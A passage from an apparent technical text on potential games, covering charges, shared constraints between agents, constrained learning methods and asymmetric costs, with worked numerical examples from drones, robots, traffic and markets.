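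Li and Marden also point out, in *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*, that charges based on marginal effects guarantee a potential game, but an agent may need to know about many others to work out its own charge. If the total cost depends on a combination of everyone's actions, the charge does too. This is a problem in many engineered systems, where each agent can communicate only with a few neighbours.

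They solve this for smooth, convex total costs by letting agents choose more than their own actions. Each agent keeps an estimate of every agent's action, and in each round it can change its own action and pass parts of its estimates to its neighbours. The passing rules ensure that the estimates of any one action always average to the true value. Each agent's cost combines the total cost, evaluated at its own and its neighbours' estimates, with a penalty for disagreement between those estimates.

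Li and Marden prove that this game has a potential that covers both actions and estimates. At every equilibrium, all the estimates are correct and the actions minimise the total cost. The communication network must be connected and meet one further mild condition, such as having an odd number of agents. The drawback is that the agents must keep many estimates, 10,000 for a group of 100.

Charges also take money from the agents. In the position example, each agent pays a charge of 0.36 at (1.2, 1.8) on top of its own cost of 1.8. The total of 2.16 is more than its cost of 2 before the charges, so both agents would object unless the designer returned the money. Similarly, Pigou's drivers on the narrow road spend 30 minutes driving and pay a toll worth another 30, so they are no better off than before. Everyone gains only if the planner shares out the revenue, worth 15 minutes per driver, in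 a way that doesn't depend on which road a driver chooses.

The baseline determines whether the designer collects money or pays it out. The charge of 0.36 is based on the assumption that an absent agent would cause the other no cost. If the baseline is instead that the agent stays at its own target, each agent is paid 2.88 for moving towards the other, and the designer pays 5.76 in total. The agents choose the same positions under either baseline.

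Shapley-value charges avoid this problem because they always add up to the total cost. An agent's Shapley charge is the amount by which its arrival raises the total when agents join the group one at a time, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. Li and Marden note that these charges also always produce a potential game.

The potential that Shapley charges produce, however, need not be the total cost. On a road with n drivers, the drivers are interchangeable, so each pays an equal share of nc(n), which is c(n). This equals the travel time each driver already had, so the charges leave Pigou's drivers on the narrow road. In the position example, the charges split the double cost of distance equally and reproduce J₁ and J₂. They work better in the dilemma. If the players start from mutual cooperation and share out the loss that defection causes, a lone defector receives 3 and the cooperator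 6, while two defectors receive 1 each, so both players prefer to cooperate. A designer who must balance the budget should therefore work out the new equilibria before adopting these charges.

Making the total cost the potential can also require smaller learning steps. In the position example, the largest curvature is 10 for C and 6 for Φ, so the step-size limit for simultaneous updates falls from ⅓ to 0.2. With a step size of 0.2, the agents settled almost immediately with Φ, but with C they would jump back and forth forever from most starting points.

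Bad equilibria can also survive the charges. In the game with three agents and six resources, marginal charges raise the price of a resource with n users from n to 2n − 1. At the equilibrium with a total cost of 15, each agent now pays 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. An agent that switched alone to its short option would pay 5 + 3 = 8. Before the charges it was indifferent, and now it has a reason to stay. The charges make the worst equilibrium more stable because the total cost rises when only one agent switches.

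One way to avoid equilibria with poor potential is to let agents see others' actions before choosing their own. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that choose in a fixed order, where each can see some of the earlier agents' actions, in *Natural Policy Gradient for Bayesian Network Policies in Markov Potential Games*. They prove that if every agent sees all the earlier actions and keeps trying every action with some probability, any policies close to an equilibrium also come close to the best potential. When agents choose independently, an equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from the best potential.

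Suppose the two drones usually pass on the right, and the second can see which side the first has chosen. The first sometimes tries the left, and the second learns to respond by going left too. After that, the first prefers the left every time. However, the agents need to communicate at every step, and the number of earlier actions they must learn to respond to grows quickly with the size of the group. The bound on learning time in the paper by Chen and colleagues grows exponentially with the number of agents when each sees all the earlier actions. The guarantee also applies to the potential, so it yields the lowest total cost only if the agents have identical costs or if charges have already made the potential equal to the total cost.

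### Whose costs count

So far, the total cost has included only the agents' own costs. When their actions affect other people, a lower total cost can make things worse overall. In the standard example, an oligopoly, Apt and Schäfer note that the best price for the firms together is higher than the price at the Nash equilibrium. Competition lowers the firms' total profit but benefits buyers.

Suppose three firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 100 minus their total output. Each buyer gains the difference between what the product is worth to them and the price they pay.

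| Outcome | Output | Price | Firms' total profit | Buyers' total gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm maximises its own profit | 75 | 25 | 1,875 | 2,812.5 | 4,687.5 |
| Firms maximise their total profit | 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| Highest sum for firms and buyers | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If the group includes only the firms, competition reduces their total profit to a quarter below the maximum. If it also includes buyers, competition achieves 94% of the highest possible combined benefit to firms and buyers, and cooperation among the firms lowers this to 75%.

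Apart from the units, these firms are playing the game that Gilles and colleagues use to model the overuse of a common resource, with output in place of extraction and price in place of what is left of the resource. They study groups of users who agree to limit their extraction and announce it before the others choose, which they compare to forming a cartel. With eight users, an agreement among five is stable because a member's payoff would fall from 1/80 to 1/100 after leaving, and an outsider's would fall from 1/64 to 1/72 after joining. The agreement raises the total payoff by about 11%. That is a modest success for a fishery, but among eight firms the same agreement would raise the price from about 11 to 12.5 at the buyers' expense.

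A marginal charge can become a payment, depending on whose gains and losses the designer counts. When each of the three firms produces 25 units, one more unit from any of them lowers the price by about 1. The other two firms lose about 50 on the 50 units they sell, and buyers save about 75 on the 75 units they buy. A designer who counts only the firms would charge a firm about 50 for the extra unit, while one who also counts the buyers would pay the firm about 25.

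## Handling constraints that agents share

A driver with only 20 litres of fuel can't take some routes, whatever the other drivers do, so the fuel budget is a private limit. If two drones must stay a metre apart, where one may fly depends on where the other is, so the minimum distance is a shared constraint. The theory of potential games still holds under private limits. Under a shared constraint, however, selfish agents can get stuck at a poor outcome even if the potential equals the total cost and has a single minimum.

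### Permitted actions that depend on the others

One can handle private limits by deleting each agent's forbidden actions before the game starts, which leaves an ordinary potential game. A private limit may also apply to an average, as when a driver who randomises can take the long route on at most 30% of days. *Computing Nash Equilibria in Potential Games with Private Uncoupled Constraints* (Patris, Stavroulakis et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for such games. Each agent follows the gradient of its own cost plus a penalty for breaking its own limits, and doesn't need to know anyone else's limits. The algorithm needs at most on the order of 1/ε⁶ rounds, and the agents may end up breaking their limits by a small amount of order ε.

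A shared constraint applies to combinations of actions. Let S be the set of permitted combinations. A constrained equilibrium, also called a generalised Nash equilibrium, is a combination x in S such that

Jᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≤ Jᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every yᵢ for which (yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) is in S.

At an equilibrium, each agent plays the best action that the others' choices leave open to it. As in games without constraints, any combination that minimises a potential Φ within S is an equilibrium. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) proves the same for games with changing states. In finite games, permitted improvements made one at a time must still end, but they can end at many more combinations of actions than they could without constraints.

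### Stuck at an unequal split

Two agents must together supply at least 1 unit of something, such as electricity. Agent 1 supplies x₁ at a cost of x₁², and agent 2 supplies x₂ at a cost of x₂². Neither can supply a negative amount. Each agent's cost depends only on its own action, so the potential is

Φ = x₁² + x₂²,

which is also the total cost. The best split is (0.5, 0.5), with a total cost of 0.5.

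At (1, 0), the total cost is 1. Agent 1 would like to supply less, but total supply would then fall below 1. Agent 2 could make room by supplying more, but has no reason to, because its cost would rise from 0. So (1, 0) is a constrained equilibrium, as is every other split in which the supplies add up to exactly 1. To move from (1, 0) to a split that lowers the total cost and still meets the constraint, agent 2 would have to supply more while agent 1 supplied less.

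The agents' final split depends on who moves first. Suppose they start at (0.9, 0.6), which is half a unit more than necessary. If agent 1 moves first, it cuts its supply to 0.4, and the total cost is 0.52. If agent 2 moves first, it cuts its supply to 0.1, and the total cost is 0.82. In both cases, the first agent to move uses up all the slack, so neither can cut its supply any further.

Without the shared constraint, the agents couldn't get stuck away from the minimum of Φ. Φ is smooth and convex, so if no agent could lower it alone, all its slopes would be zero and the group would be at the minimum. On the edge of the permitted set, the slopes needn't be zero. At (1, 0), the slope in agent 1's action is 2, and the group could lower Φ by moving along the edge. But each agent can change only its own action, which would either violate the constraint or raise that agent's cost.

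The loss grows with the number of agents. If N agents must supply 1 unit together, the total cost is lowest when each supplies 1/N, which gives N × (1/N)² = 1/N. At the worst equilibrium, one agent supplies everything at a cost of 1. The price of anarchy is therefore N, or 10 for ten agents. The smoothness argument for linear congestion games doesn't help here because it requires an agent to switch alone from 1 to 0.5, which would break the constraint.

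### One price for everyone

Suppose a coordinator drops the supply requirement and instead pays agent i a price λᵢ for each unit it supplies. Agent i then minimises xᵢ² − λᵢxᵢ and supplies λᵢ/2. With suitable prices, the coordinator can bring about any of the constrained equilibria.

| Supplies | Total cost | Price for agent 1 | Price for agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.68 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
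| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Only the equal split gives both agents the same Lagrange multiplier on the shared requirement. A constrained equilibrium with a common multiplier is called a variational equilibrium. The multiplier measures how much an agent's loss would fall, per unit, if the requirement were slightly looser. At (1, 0), agent 1's loss would fall by 2 per unit and agent 2's would not change.

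The name comes from an equivalent definition for convex games. Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad (2026), in *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking*, define x as a variational equilibrium if

Σᵢ (∂Jᵢ/∂xᵢ)(x) · (yᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0 for every permitted combination y.

With an exact potential, the left side is ∇Φ(x) · (y − x), so the condition covers joint moves as well as solo ones. At (1, 0), the slopes of Φ are 2 and 0. Moving towards (0.5, 0.5) gives 2 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.5 = −1, which is negative, so (1, 0) fails the condition. If Φ and the permitted set are both convex, the variational equilibria are exactly the points that minimise Φ within the set.

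*The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* (Kulkarni, 2019) gives a practical reason to expect a common price. An administrator can charge agents different prices only if it can tell them apart, so it must charge anonymous agents the same price.

The coordinator can find the price by trial and error, raising it when supply is short and lowering it when there is too much. In the example, if the price starts at 0 and rises each round by half the shortfall, the agents' total supply in the first four rounds is 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The agents approach the equal split but break the constraint in every round, which may be acceptable in a simulation but not on a power grid.

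Tatarenko and colleagues propose a method that combines each agent's own slope with a penalty for the amount by which the group breaks the constraint, so it needs no prices. It is designed so that, among the combinations of actions that carry no penalty, the agents settle at the variational equilibrium. As in Li and Marden's design, agents exchange estimates of everyone's actions with their neighbours. After t rounds, the squared distance from the variational equilibrium is of order 1/t if each agent's range of actions is bounded and some combination satisfies all the shared constraints with room to spare. The constraints must be convex, and the agents' slopes must satisfy a strong condition that ensures there is only one variational equilibrium. The game doesn't need a potential. Each agent corrects its action only to satisfy its private limits, so the group may still break the shared constraint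 while it learns.

### When the common price is efficient

Kulkarni studies agents who divide a resource of fixed capacity and always want more of it. When each agent's payoff depends only on its own share, the common-price equilibrium gives the highest possible total payoff. Each agent takes more until another unit is worth no more to it than the price. Any two agents who end up with some of the resource therefore value another unit equally, so transferring some from one to the other can't raise the total.

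Other constrained equilibria can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the capacity is 1, and a unit is worth 1 to agent 1 and 0.01 to agent 2. If agent 2 holds everything, agent 1 can't take any, and agent 2 doesn't want to give any up. The total payoff is 1% of the maximum, and would be even lower if agent 2 valued the resource less. A common price rules this out. At a price of 1, agent 2 wants nothing and agent 1 is willing to take it all.

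This result assumes that agents treat the price as given. Kulkarni compares it with a mechanism in which agents receive shares in proportion to their bids. If the agents account for how their own bids move the price, the total payoff can fall to 75% of the maximum.

More generally, a common price maximises the total payoff whenever that total is itself an exact potential, because the price selects the outcome with the highest potential. When the total isn't an exact potential, the price still maximises the potential, but the result can be arbitrarily bad for the group. A two-agent version of Kulkarni's example shows why. Agent 1 receives 0.01 for each unit it holds. Agent 2 receives 0.02 for each unit it holds, plus 1 for each unit that agent 1 holds. At a common price of 0.02, agent 1 takes nothing and agent 2 takes the whole unit, for a total payoff of 0.02. This is about 2% of the maximum,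 1.01, which they would reach if agent 1 held the unit instead. Agent 2 would gain greatly from that, but reducing its own share doesn't by itself increase agent 1's.

A common price deals with the unequal burden of the constraint, but it does not change any effects that agents ignore. An engineer may need both a common price and charges for those effects.

A shared constraint can sometimes make selfish behaviour efficient. In the fishery game of Gilles and colleagues, user i receives xᵢ(1 − X), where X is the total extraction, and 99 selfish users achieve only 4% of the highest total payoff. If a rule caps total extraction at ½, every user gains by extracting more while the total is below the cap, so X is exactly ½ at any constrained equilibrium. The total payoff is then ¼, the highest possible. This holds even if the price isn't common, because the total payoff depends only on X. A common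 price also makes the shares equal. Kulkarni proves that the common-price equilibrium is efficient for a class of games with payoffs of this form.

Kulkarni also suggests ways to limit the loss in total payoff when the agents might reach a constrained equilibrium without a common price. If giving any agent one more unit always adds between α and β to the total payoff, every constrained equilibrium achieves at least α/β of the maximum. An administrator can also charge a toll per unit to drive out agents who value the resource little. If three agents have payoffs of 1, 0.6 and 0.01 per unit, a toll of 0.5 makes the third withdraw. The worst remaining equilibrium gives everything to the second agent, so the group achieves 60% of the maximum instead of 1%. But a toll above 1 would drive out all three, and the resource would go unused.

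### When no price works

When agents randomise independently, the set of permitted joint strategies can be non-convex, and Lagrange multipliers may then fail altogether. Alatur and colleagues show this with two agents who always receive the same reward and each choose action 1 or action 2.

| | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 4 |

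The shared constraint is that both may choose action 2 with a probability of at most ½. Let p and q be the agents' probabilities of choosing action 2. The expected reward is

3 − p − q + 3pq,

and the constraint is pq ≤ ½. The best permitted choice is p = q = √½ ≈ 0.71, which gives a reward of about 3.09. (One line of the paper misprints this as 3.) The agents then choose different actions 41% of the time, and this keeps the reward low.

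A shared coin would solve the problem. If both agents choose action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails, they always choose the same action. Their expected reward is 3.5, and they only just satisfy the constraint. Independent agents can't do this because it requires their choices to be correlated.

Now replace the constraint with a price λ, charged on the amount by which pq exceeds ½ and paid out when it falls short. The agents maximise

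3 − p − q + 3pq + λ(½ − pq).

For any fixed λ, this expression is highest when neither agent randomises. It equals 3 + λ/2 if both choose action 1 and 4 − λ/2 if both choose action 2. When λ is below 1, both choose action 2 and always break the limit. When λ is above 1, both choose action 1 and receive only 3. At exactly 1, the two options tie at 3.5, so the method may return either. No value of λ leads the agents to the best permitted choice, for which the expression equals only 3.09 at λ = 1.

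The price method therefore gives an upper bound of 3.5 on the reward, which independent agents can't reach. A single agent that controls both actions can reach it by tossing the coin itself. Alatur and colleagues note that earlier work reported good experimental results, but no guarantees, for price methods with agents that share a common reward. Their example shows that such a method can return a policy that breaks the limit even when it solves its own problem exactly.

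### Learning inside the permitted set

Alatur and colleagues instead have agents take turns. The agents start with policies that satisfy the constraint. In each round, every agent finds the best policy the constraint allows it while the others keep theirs, and the agent with the most to gain switches to its new policy. This continues until no agent can gain more than a small amount by switching.

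For a target accuracy ε, each switch raises the potential by more than ε/2. With n agents, H steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, the potential can rise by at most nH, so there can be at most 2nH/ε switches. For two agents, six steps and ε = 0.1, that is 240. Each switch takes a lot of computation, though, because every agent must first solve a planning problem with constraints. If the agents must also learn how the environment behaves, they need on the order of 1/ε³ samples with a simulator that they can query at will, and 1/ε⁵ if they learn from play without breaking the constraint.

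The agents must start from a joint policy that fully satisfies the constraint and keep satisfying it throughout learning. If they tolerated small violations, they could get stuck at a policy that breaks the limit and that no agent can fix alone. With one constraint, they can find a starting policy by treating the group as a single agent that minimises the constrained quantity and ignores rewards. This problem has a deterministic solution, which the agents can split into individual policies.

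In one test, two agents crossed a four-by-four grid from the same corner to a target worth 10. Meeting on any square other than the start or the target counted as a collision, and the expected number of collisions had to stay below 0.1. Starting from policies without collisions, the agents learned to collide once with a probability of 0.1. The price method could return policies that always collide once. Because the constraint limited only the average, the agents could use up their whole allowance of collisions, so a designer who wants none has to write that into the constraint.

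Agents that take turns can still reach poor equilibria. In the game with rewards of 3, 2 and 4, suppose each agent starts by choosing action 2 half the time. The agent that moves first raises its probability to 1, which brings pq to the limit of ½. The other agent would also gain by raising its probability, but the constraint now prevents it, so the reward stays at 3.

#### Updating at the same time

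*Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) presents a method in which all agents update at once. Both the potential and the constraint can be nonconvex, so the method solves a series of easier problems instead. In each round, it adds a penalty to both the potential and the constrained quantity for moving away from the current policies. If the penalty is strong enough, each problem has only one solution, close to the current policies.

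The agents solve each of these problems in small steps. Every agent steps in the direction that lowers its own cost if their estimate of the limited quantity is acceptable, or in the direction that lowers that quantity if the estimate is too high. Each agent needs to know only its own actions, its own costs, the state and the shared measure of the constraint.

With exact gradients, the number of steps is of order 1/ε⁴, and learning from samples takes order 1/ε⁷. The starting policies must satisfy the constraint with room to spare, and every later problem must leave similar room. The agents also aren't fully independent, because at the end of each round they return to a randomly chosen policy from that round, and the proof assumes that they all choose the same one.

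Jordan and colleagues tested the method on factories that can earn a profit of 2 from clean production or 4 from dirty production. If any factory chooses dirty production, all of them pay a pollution tax of 4 in the next step. The shared constraint limited how much clean production the factories could choose, to keep total output from falling too low. Groups of two, four and eight factories converged to policies that approximately satisfied this constraint. In a second test, electricity sellers learned to keep their expected total supply within a cap.

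#### Keeping a distance from the limit

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, use a logarithmic barrier to keep the agents within the constraint throughout learning. Each agent subtracts from its cost the term

η log(slack),

where the slack is the distance from the limit and η is a small positive number. As the slack approaches zero, its logarithm falls without bound, so the adjusted cost becomes enormous. All agents subtract the same term, so the game still has a potential, namely Φ with that term subtracted once. The agents then all take gradient steps at the same time. The step size shrinks near the limit, so that no joint step can cross it.

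In the supply example, agent i minimises xᵢ² − η log(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Its slope is

2xᵢ − η/(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

The second term gives both agents the same incentive to supply more, and this incentive grows as the slack runs out. If they start at (1, 0.01) with η = 0.01, the incentive is 1. Agent 1's slope is then 1 and agent 2's is −0.98, so agent 1 supplies less and agent 2 supplies almost equally more. They move along the edge, which turn-taking without the barrier can't do, and approach a split of about 0.505 each. The total cost there is 0.51, slightly above the optimum.

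The general guarantee is weaker than this example suggests. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove that, within on the order of 1/ε³ rounds, some point along the way is a constrained equilibrium to within ε. At (1, 0.01), agent 1 can save only about 0.02 by itself, so the starting point already qualifies for ε = 0.02. The agents go on to reach an equal split because this particular problem is convex.

The barrier also helps in the game with rewards of 3, 2 and 4. If both agents start with a probability of 0.5, barrier steps with η = 0.01 raise each probability to about 0.70 and give a reward of 3.08, compared with 3 for turn-taking. But if they start at 0.2, both move towards always choosing action 1, which is also an equilibrium and gives a reward of about 3.

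The barrier adds a factor of 1/ε to the convergence bound, which is of order 1/ε² without shared constraints. It also needs a starting point that satisfies the constraints with some slack. Jordan and Kamgarpour point out that finding any permitted point can be NP-hard, even for two agents whose constraint involves only products of their actions. In practice, the designer has to know a safe way for the group to begin. The proof also requires exact gradients, and each agent's payoff and the shared constraints must be concave in that agent's own action. It therefore covers agents that randomise in a one-step game, but generally not games with changing states.

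One test of the method used a two-agent task with a limit on the product of the agents' contributions. The other used a network in which five agents each sent traffic along a path, and two links had capacities of 2.7 and 7. In both tests, the agents converged to an approximate equilibrium without ever breaking a constraint.

| Method | Who updates | Rounds with exact information | Constraint during learning | Main requirement |
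|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-taking | One agent per round | Order 1/ε, with full planning problems in each | Always satisfied | Someone compares the agents' gains |
| Proximal updates | All agents | Order 1/ε⁴ | May be broken | All agents observe the same limited quantity |
| Logarithmic barrier | All agents | Order 1/ε³ | Always satisfied | Concave payoffs and constraints in each agent's own action |

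All three must start from a point that satisfies the constraint, and none is guaranteed to reach the constrained equilibrium with the lowest potential. Satisfying the constraint throughout learning probably matters more than the difference in rates when agents learn on real equipment.

### Planning paths with a minimum distance

The path planners described earlier penalised vehicles for coming close to each other. A strong penalty makes a collision unlikely but doesn't rule one out. *Efficient Constrained Multi-Agent Trajectory Optimization using Dynamic Potential Games* (Bhatt, Jia and Mehr, 2022) makes the minimum distance a shared constraint instead. Each vehicle's cost then depends only on its own path and controls, so the sum of these costs is an exact potential. Minimising this sum subject to all the constraints gives a constrained equilibrium. This also removes the need for collision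 penalties to match between vehicles.

The single problem also gives every vehicle the same Lagrange multiplier on each shared constraint. Bhatt and colleagues compare the optimality conditions of the joint problem with those of the vehicles' separate problems, and the two coincide when these multipliers are equal across vehicles. Minimising a weighted sum of the vehicles' objectives would select a different equilibrium, in which vehicles with smaller weights take more of the detour.

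In a simulation, four wheeled robots started at the corners of a 3-metre square and swapped places diagonally, keeping at least 0.3 metres apart. Over 200 random sets of starting conditions, the joint planner took 26 milliseconds on average, compared with 577 for Algames, an earlier solver for constrained games. The joint planner's times varied more, with a standard deviation of 34 milliseconds against 28 for Algames. Most of its plans took around 20 milliseconds, so a few must have taken far longer, which matters for a robot that has to replan on a fixed schedule.

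In a hardware experiment, two small quadcopters carried a half-metre rod past two people walking through the same room. The rod added another shared constraint, because the quadcopters had to stay exactly its length apart. They repeatedly planned half a second ahead and turned the rod to get around the people. The planner assumed that the people would also plan their paths to avoid the quadcopters.

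That assumption is risky because two drones that meet head-on may follow different equilibria even after they have agreed on sides. Suppose they must pass at least 1 metre apart, and drone i incurs a penalty of xᵢ² for moving aside by xᵢ. This is the supply game again. A joint plan moves each drone aside by 0.5 metres. If one drone follows that plan but the other flies straight, as it would at the equilibrium (1, 0), they pass only 0.5 metres apart. Frequent replanning helps if there is still time to move the remaining half metre.

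### When each agent has its own limit

All of these results assume that every agent respects the same shared constraints. Suppose that drone 1 requires a distance of only 1 metre, but drone 2 requires 2 metres, and each moves aside only as far as it needs to meet its own requirement. If they start by moving aside 0.5 metres each, drone 2 moves out to 1.5 metres. Drone 1 then has more room than it requires and returns to 0, so drone 2 moves out to 2 metres. This is the only equilibrium. Drone 2 does all the moving at a cost of 4, whereas the two could keep 2 metres apart at a total cost of 2 by moving aside 1 metre each.

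Jordan and colleagues mention a simple fix for agents that set different limits on the same quantity. If the agents can tell each other their limits, they can all adopt the strictest one. Both drones would then keep 2 metres apart, and the equal split would become an equilibrium. There would be other equilibria too, so the drones would still need a method such as a common price to reach the equal split.

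When agents have limits on different quantities, there may be no equilibrium. Jordan and Kamgarpour give an example in which agent 1 has cost x₁ and agent 2 has cost x₂, with both actions between 0 and 1. Each action could represent the amount of backup power that an agent pays to keep ready. Each agent's only limit is on the other's action. Agent 1 requires x₂ to be at least 0.5, and agent 2 requires x₁ to be at least 0.5.

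At an equilibrium, both limits would have to hold, so each agent would supply at least 0.5. But either agent could then cut its supply to 0 without breaking its own limit, so no combination is an equilibrium, even though x₁ + x₂ is an exact potential. The usual argument would identify (0.5, 0.5) as an equilibrium because it minimises the potential over the combinations that satisfy both limits. That argument fails here because the agents can move to combinations outside that set.

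If both agents had to respect both limits, neither could go below 0.5, and (0.5, 0.5) would be an equilibrium. When agents share constraints in this way and the potential is continuous, an equilibrium exists if the permitted set is closed, bounded and not empty, because the potential then has a minimum within it. Jordan and Kamgarpour prove existence even for some games without a potential, including games whose permitted set consists of separate pieces. For agents with different constraints, Gérard Debreu proved in 1952 that an equilibrium exists under suitable convexity conditions if each agent has a permitted action whatever the others do. The backup-power game doesn't meet this last condition, because agent 1 can't satisfy its own limit once agent 2 keeps less than 0.5 ready.

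## Handling costs that are not symmetric

The path planners in earlier sections needed both vehicles in a pair to assign the same cost to coming close to each other. Real agents often assign different costs, as when a cautious driver and a reckless one approach the same junction. Some asymmetries do no harm. Others remove the exact potential but leave selfish learning as reliable as before, and a few can make it cycle forever.

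Private costs, which depend only on an agent's own action, can take any form and differ between agents without preventing the game from having a potential function. Only terms that depend on both an agent's own action and another agent's action can prevent it.

### Two agents who weigh an interaction differently

In the example of two agents choosing positions, suppose agent 1 puts weight a on the distance between them and agent 2 puts weight b on it:

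J₁ = x₁² + a(x₁ − x₂)²,

J₂ = (x₂ − 3)² + b(x₁ − x₂)².

The cross derivatives are −2a and −2b, so there is no exact potential unless a equals b. But multiplying an agent's whole cost by a positive number doesn't change which actions it prefers. Multiply J₁ by b and J₂ by a:

bJ₁ = bx₁² + ab(x₁ − x₂)²,

aJ₂ = a(x₂ − 3)² + ab(x₁ − x₂)².

The distance term is now the same in both, which gives the weighted potential

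Φ = bx₁² + a(x₂ − 3)² + ab(x₁ − x₂)².

Φ changes by b times the change in J₁ when agent 1 moves, and by a times the change in J₂ when agent 2 moves. Every selfish improvement therefore still lowers Φ, and every minimum of Φ is still a Nash equilibrium.

If a is 2 and b is 1, the agents settle at (1.5, 2.25). Agent 1, which puts more weight on the distance between them, ends up 1.5 from its target, while agent 2 ends up only 0.75 from its own. The total cost is 4.5, about 17% above the minimum of 3.86. Bindel and colleagues' limit on this excess was 12.5% for mutual influence. With a weighted potential, the agents still converge, but the earlier bounds on total cost are no longer guaranteed.

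### Cycles of three or more agents

In a larger group, let cᵢⱼ be the weight that agent i puts on its interaction with agent j. A weighted potential needs one positive number wᵢ for each agent such that

wᵢcᵢⱼ = wⱼcⱼᵢ for every pair.

For three agents, this gives three equations:

w₁c₁₂ = w₂c₂₁, w₂c₂₃ = w₃c₃₂, w₃c₃₁ = w₁c₁₃.

Multiplying them together cancels the w's and leaves

c₁₂c₂₃c₃₁ = c₂₁c₃₂c₁₃.

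The product of the weights must be the same in both directions round every cycle in the group. If it is, one can set w to 1 for one agent and work outwards to find w for the others, because every route to an agent gives the same value. Agents that interact in a chain, or only with one central agent, form no cycles, so suitable values of w always exist if all the weights are positive.

The condition fails if each agent puts weight 2 on the next agent round the cycle and weight 1 on the previous one. The products are then 8 and 1. If w₁ = 1, the first equation gives w₂ = 2 and the second gives w₃ = 4, but the third requires w₁ = 8. Ewerhart's result on smooth games implies that this group doesn't have an ordinal potential either.

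Learning can still work without a potential. If the three agents have targets t₁, t₂ and t₃ and pay for squared distances, agent 1's best response is

x₁ = (t₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)/4,

and the others' are similar. If all three best-respond at once, the largest distance from equilibrium shrinks by at least a quarter each round. Each agent's pull towards its own fixed target makes this happen. A potential is sufficient for convergence, but a group that lacks one needs a separate argument.

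Influence can also be one-way. If agent 1's cost rises with its distance from agent 2, but agent 2's cost does not depend on agent 1, then c₂₁ is zero and no positive weights can make the costs symmetric. Agent 2 goes to its target, and agent 1 then adjusts to agent 2's position.

### Planning for cautious and bold robots

*Strategic Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Domains* (Bhatt, Jia and Mehr, 2023) uses weighted potentials to plan paths for robots whose penalties for being close to each other differ. The paper proves that a game between two robots always has a weighted potential if both penalties use the same function of closeness, each multiplied by its own positive coefficient.

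Two patterns work for larger groups. In the first, each robot applies the same coefficient to all the others, so a cautious robot is equally cautious about everyone. In the second, the coefficient depends only on which robot is nearby, as when everyone keeps well clear of a lorry. Both patterns satisfy the cycle condition because the two products it compares are both c₁c₂c₃. The condition also holds when the patterns are combined, so that robot i's coefficient for robot j is i's caution multiplied by j's danger.

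If cᵢ is robot i's caution towards everyone, pᵢ its private cost and dᵢⱼ the common measure of closeness, the first pattern has the potential

Φ = Σᵢ pᵢ/cᵢ + Σ dᵢⱼ, with each pair counted once.

A cautious robot's private cost counts for less in Φ, so a planner that minimises Φ gives that robot more of the detour. In a simulation by Bhatt and colleagues, three wheeled robots swapped places in five seconds and incurred a penalty whenever two came within 2 metres of each other. The robot with the highest coefficient strayed furthest from its direct path.

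That simulation is the paper's only test with unequal coefficients. Its comparison with exact equilibria uses a two-agent game in which both weights are 1. Its timing comparison repeats the earlier four-robot test, which has no collision penalties, and adds a solver called PATH. PATH failed to converge from 11 of the 200 starting points and took roughly ten times as long as the joint planner on the rest.

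The paper's definition also lets a robot's weight change between time steps. This is too broad, because the joint planner would then trade early costs against late ones differently from the robot. Minimising the potential is guaranteed to give an equilibrium only if each robot's weight stays the same throughout the plan.

### When one agent pursues and the other flees

If one agent wants to be close to another that wants to get away, their couplings have opposite signs. No positive weights can make them equal, so there is no weighted potential. The simplest example is

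J₁ = x₁x₂, J₂ = −x₁x₂.

Agent 1 wants its action to have the opposite sign to agent 2's, and agent 2 wants the signs to match. The only equilibrium is (0, 0). If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, they move from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ − ηx₂, x₂ + ηx₁). The squared distance from the equilibrium becomes

(x₁ − ηx₂)² + (x₂ + ηx₁)² = (1 + η²)(x₁² + x₂²).

Each step multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), so the agents spiral outward. With η = 0.1, they complete a loop in about 63 steps and end it about 37% further out. In a potential game, small enough steps prevent overshooting, but here a smaller step size only slows the spiral. If the agents take turns updating, with the same small step size, they circle the equilibrium without approaching it.

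Private costs can stop the spiral. Suppose each agent also has a private cost of 0.05xᵢ², which grows as it moves away from zero. With η = 0.1, the distance shrinks by about 0.5% per step instead of growing by about 0.5%. At η = 0.2, the agents spiral outward again, but very slowly. An engineer training a pursuer and an evader should therefore compare the strength of their private costs with the strength of their conflict before choosing a step size.

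### Drivers who react differently to traffic

Rosenthal's potential for congestion games allows each driver a fixed personal penalty for using a road, but it doesn't allow traffic to slow some drivers more than others. A motorcyclist, for example, may lose little time on a crowded road that delays a van badly.

Suppose three drivers each choose one of three roads, A, B and C. Each driver has a sensitive road, which takes 10 minutes alone and 40 when shared with one other driver, and a steady road, which takes 20 minutes alone and 30 when shared. The remaining road always takes that driver 60 minutes. The sensitive and steady roads are C and B for driver 1, A and C for driver 2, and B and A for driver 3.

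| Move | Roads of drivers 1, 2 and 3 | Mover's time before | Mover's time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B, A, A | | |
| Driver 1 goes to C | C, A, A | 20 | 10 |
| Driver 2 goes to C | C, C, A | 40 | 30 |
| Driver 3 goes to B | C, C, B | 20 | 10 |
| Driver 1 goes to B | B, C, B | 40 | 30 |
| Driver 2 goes to A | B, A, B | 20 | 10 |
| Driver 3 goes to A | B, A, A | 40 | 30 |

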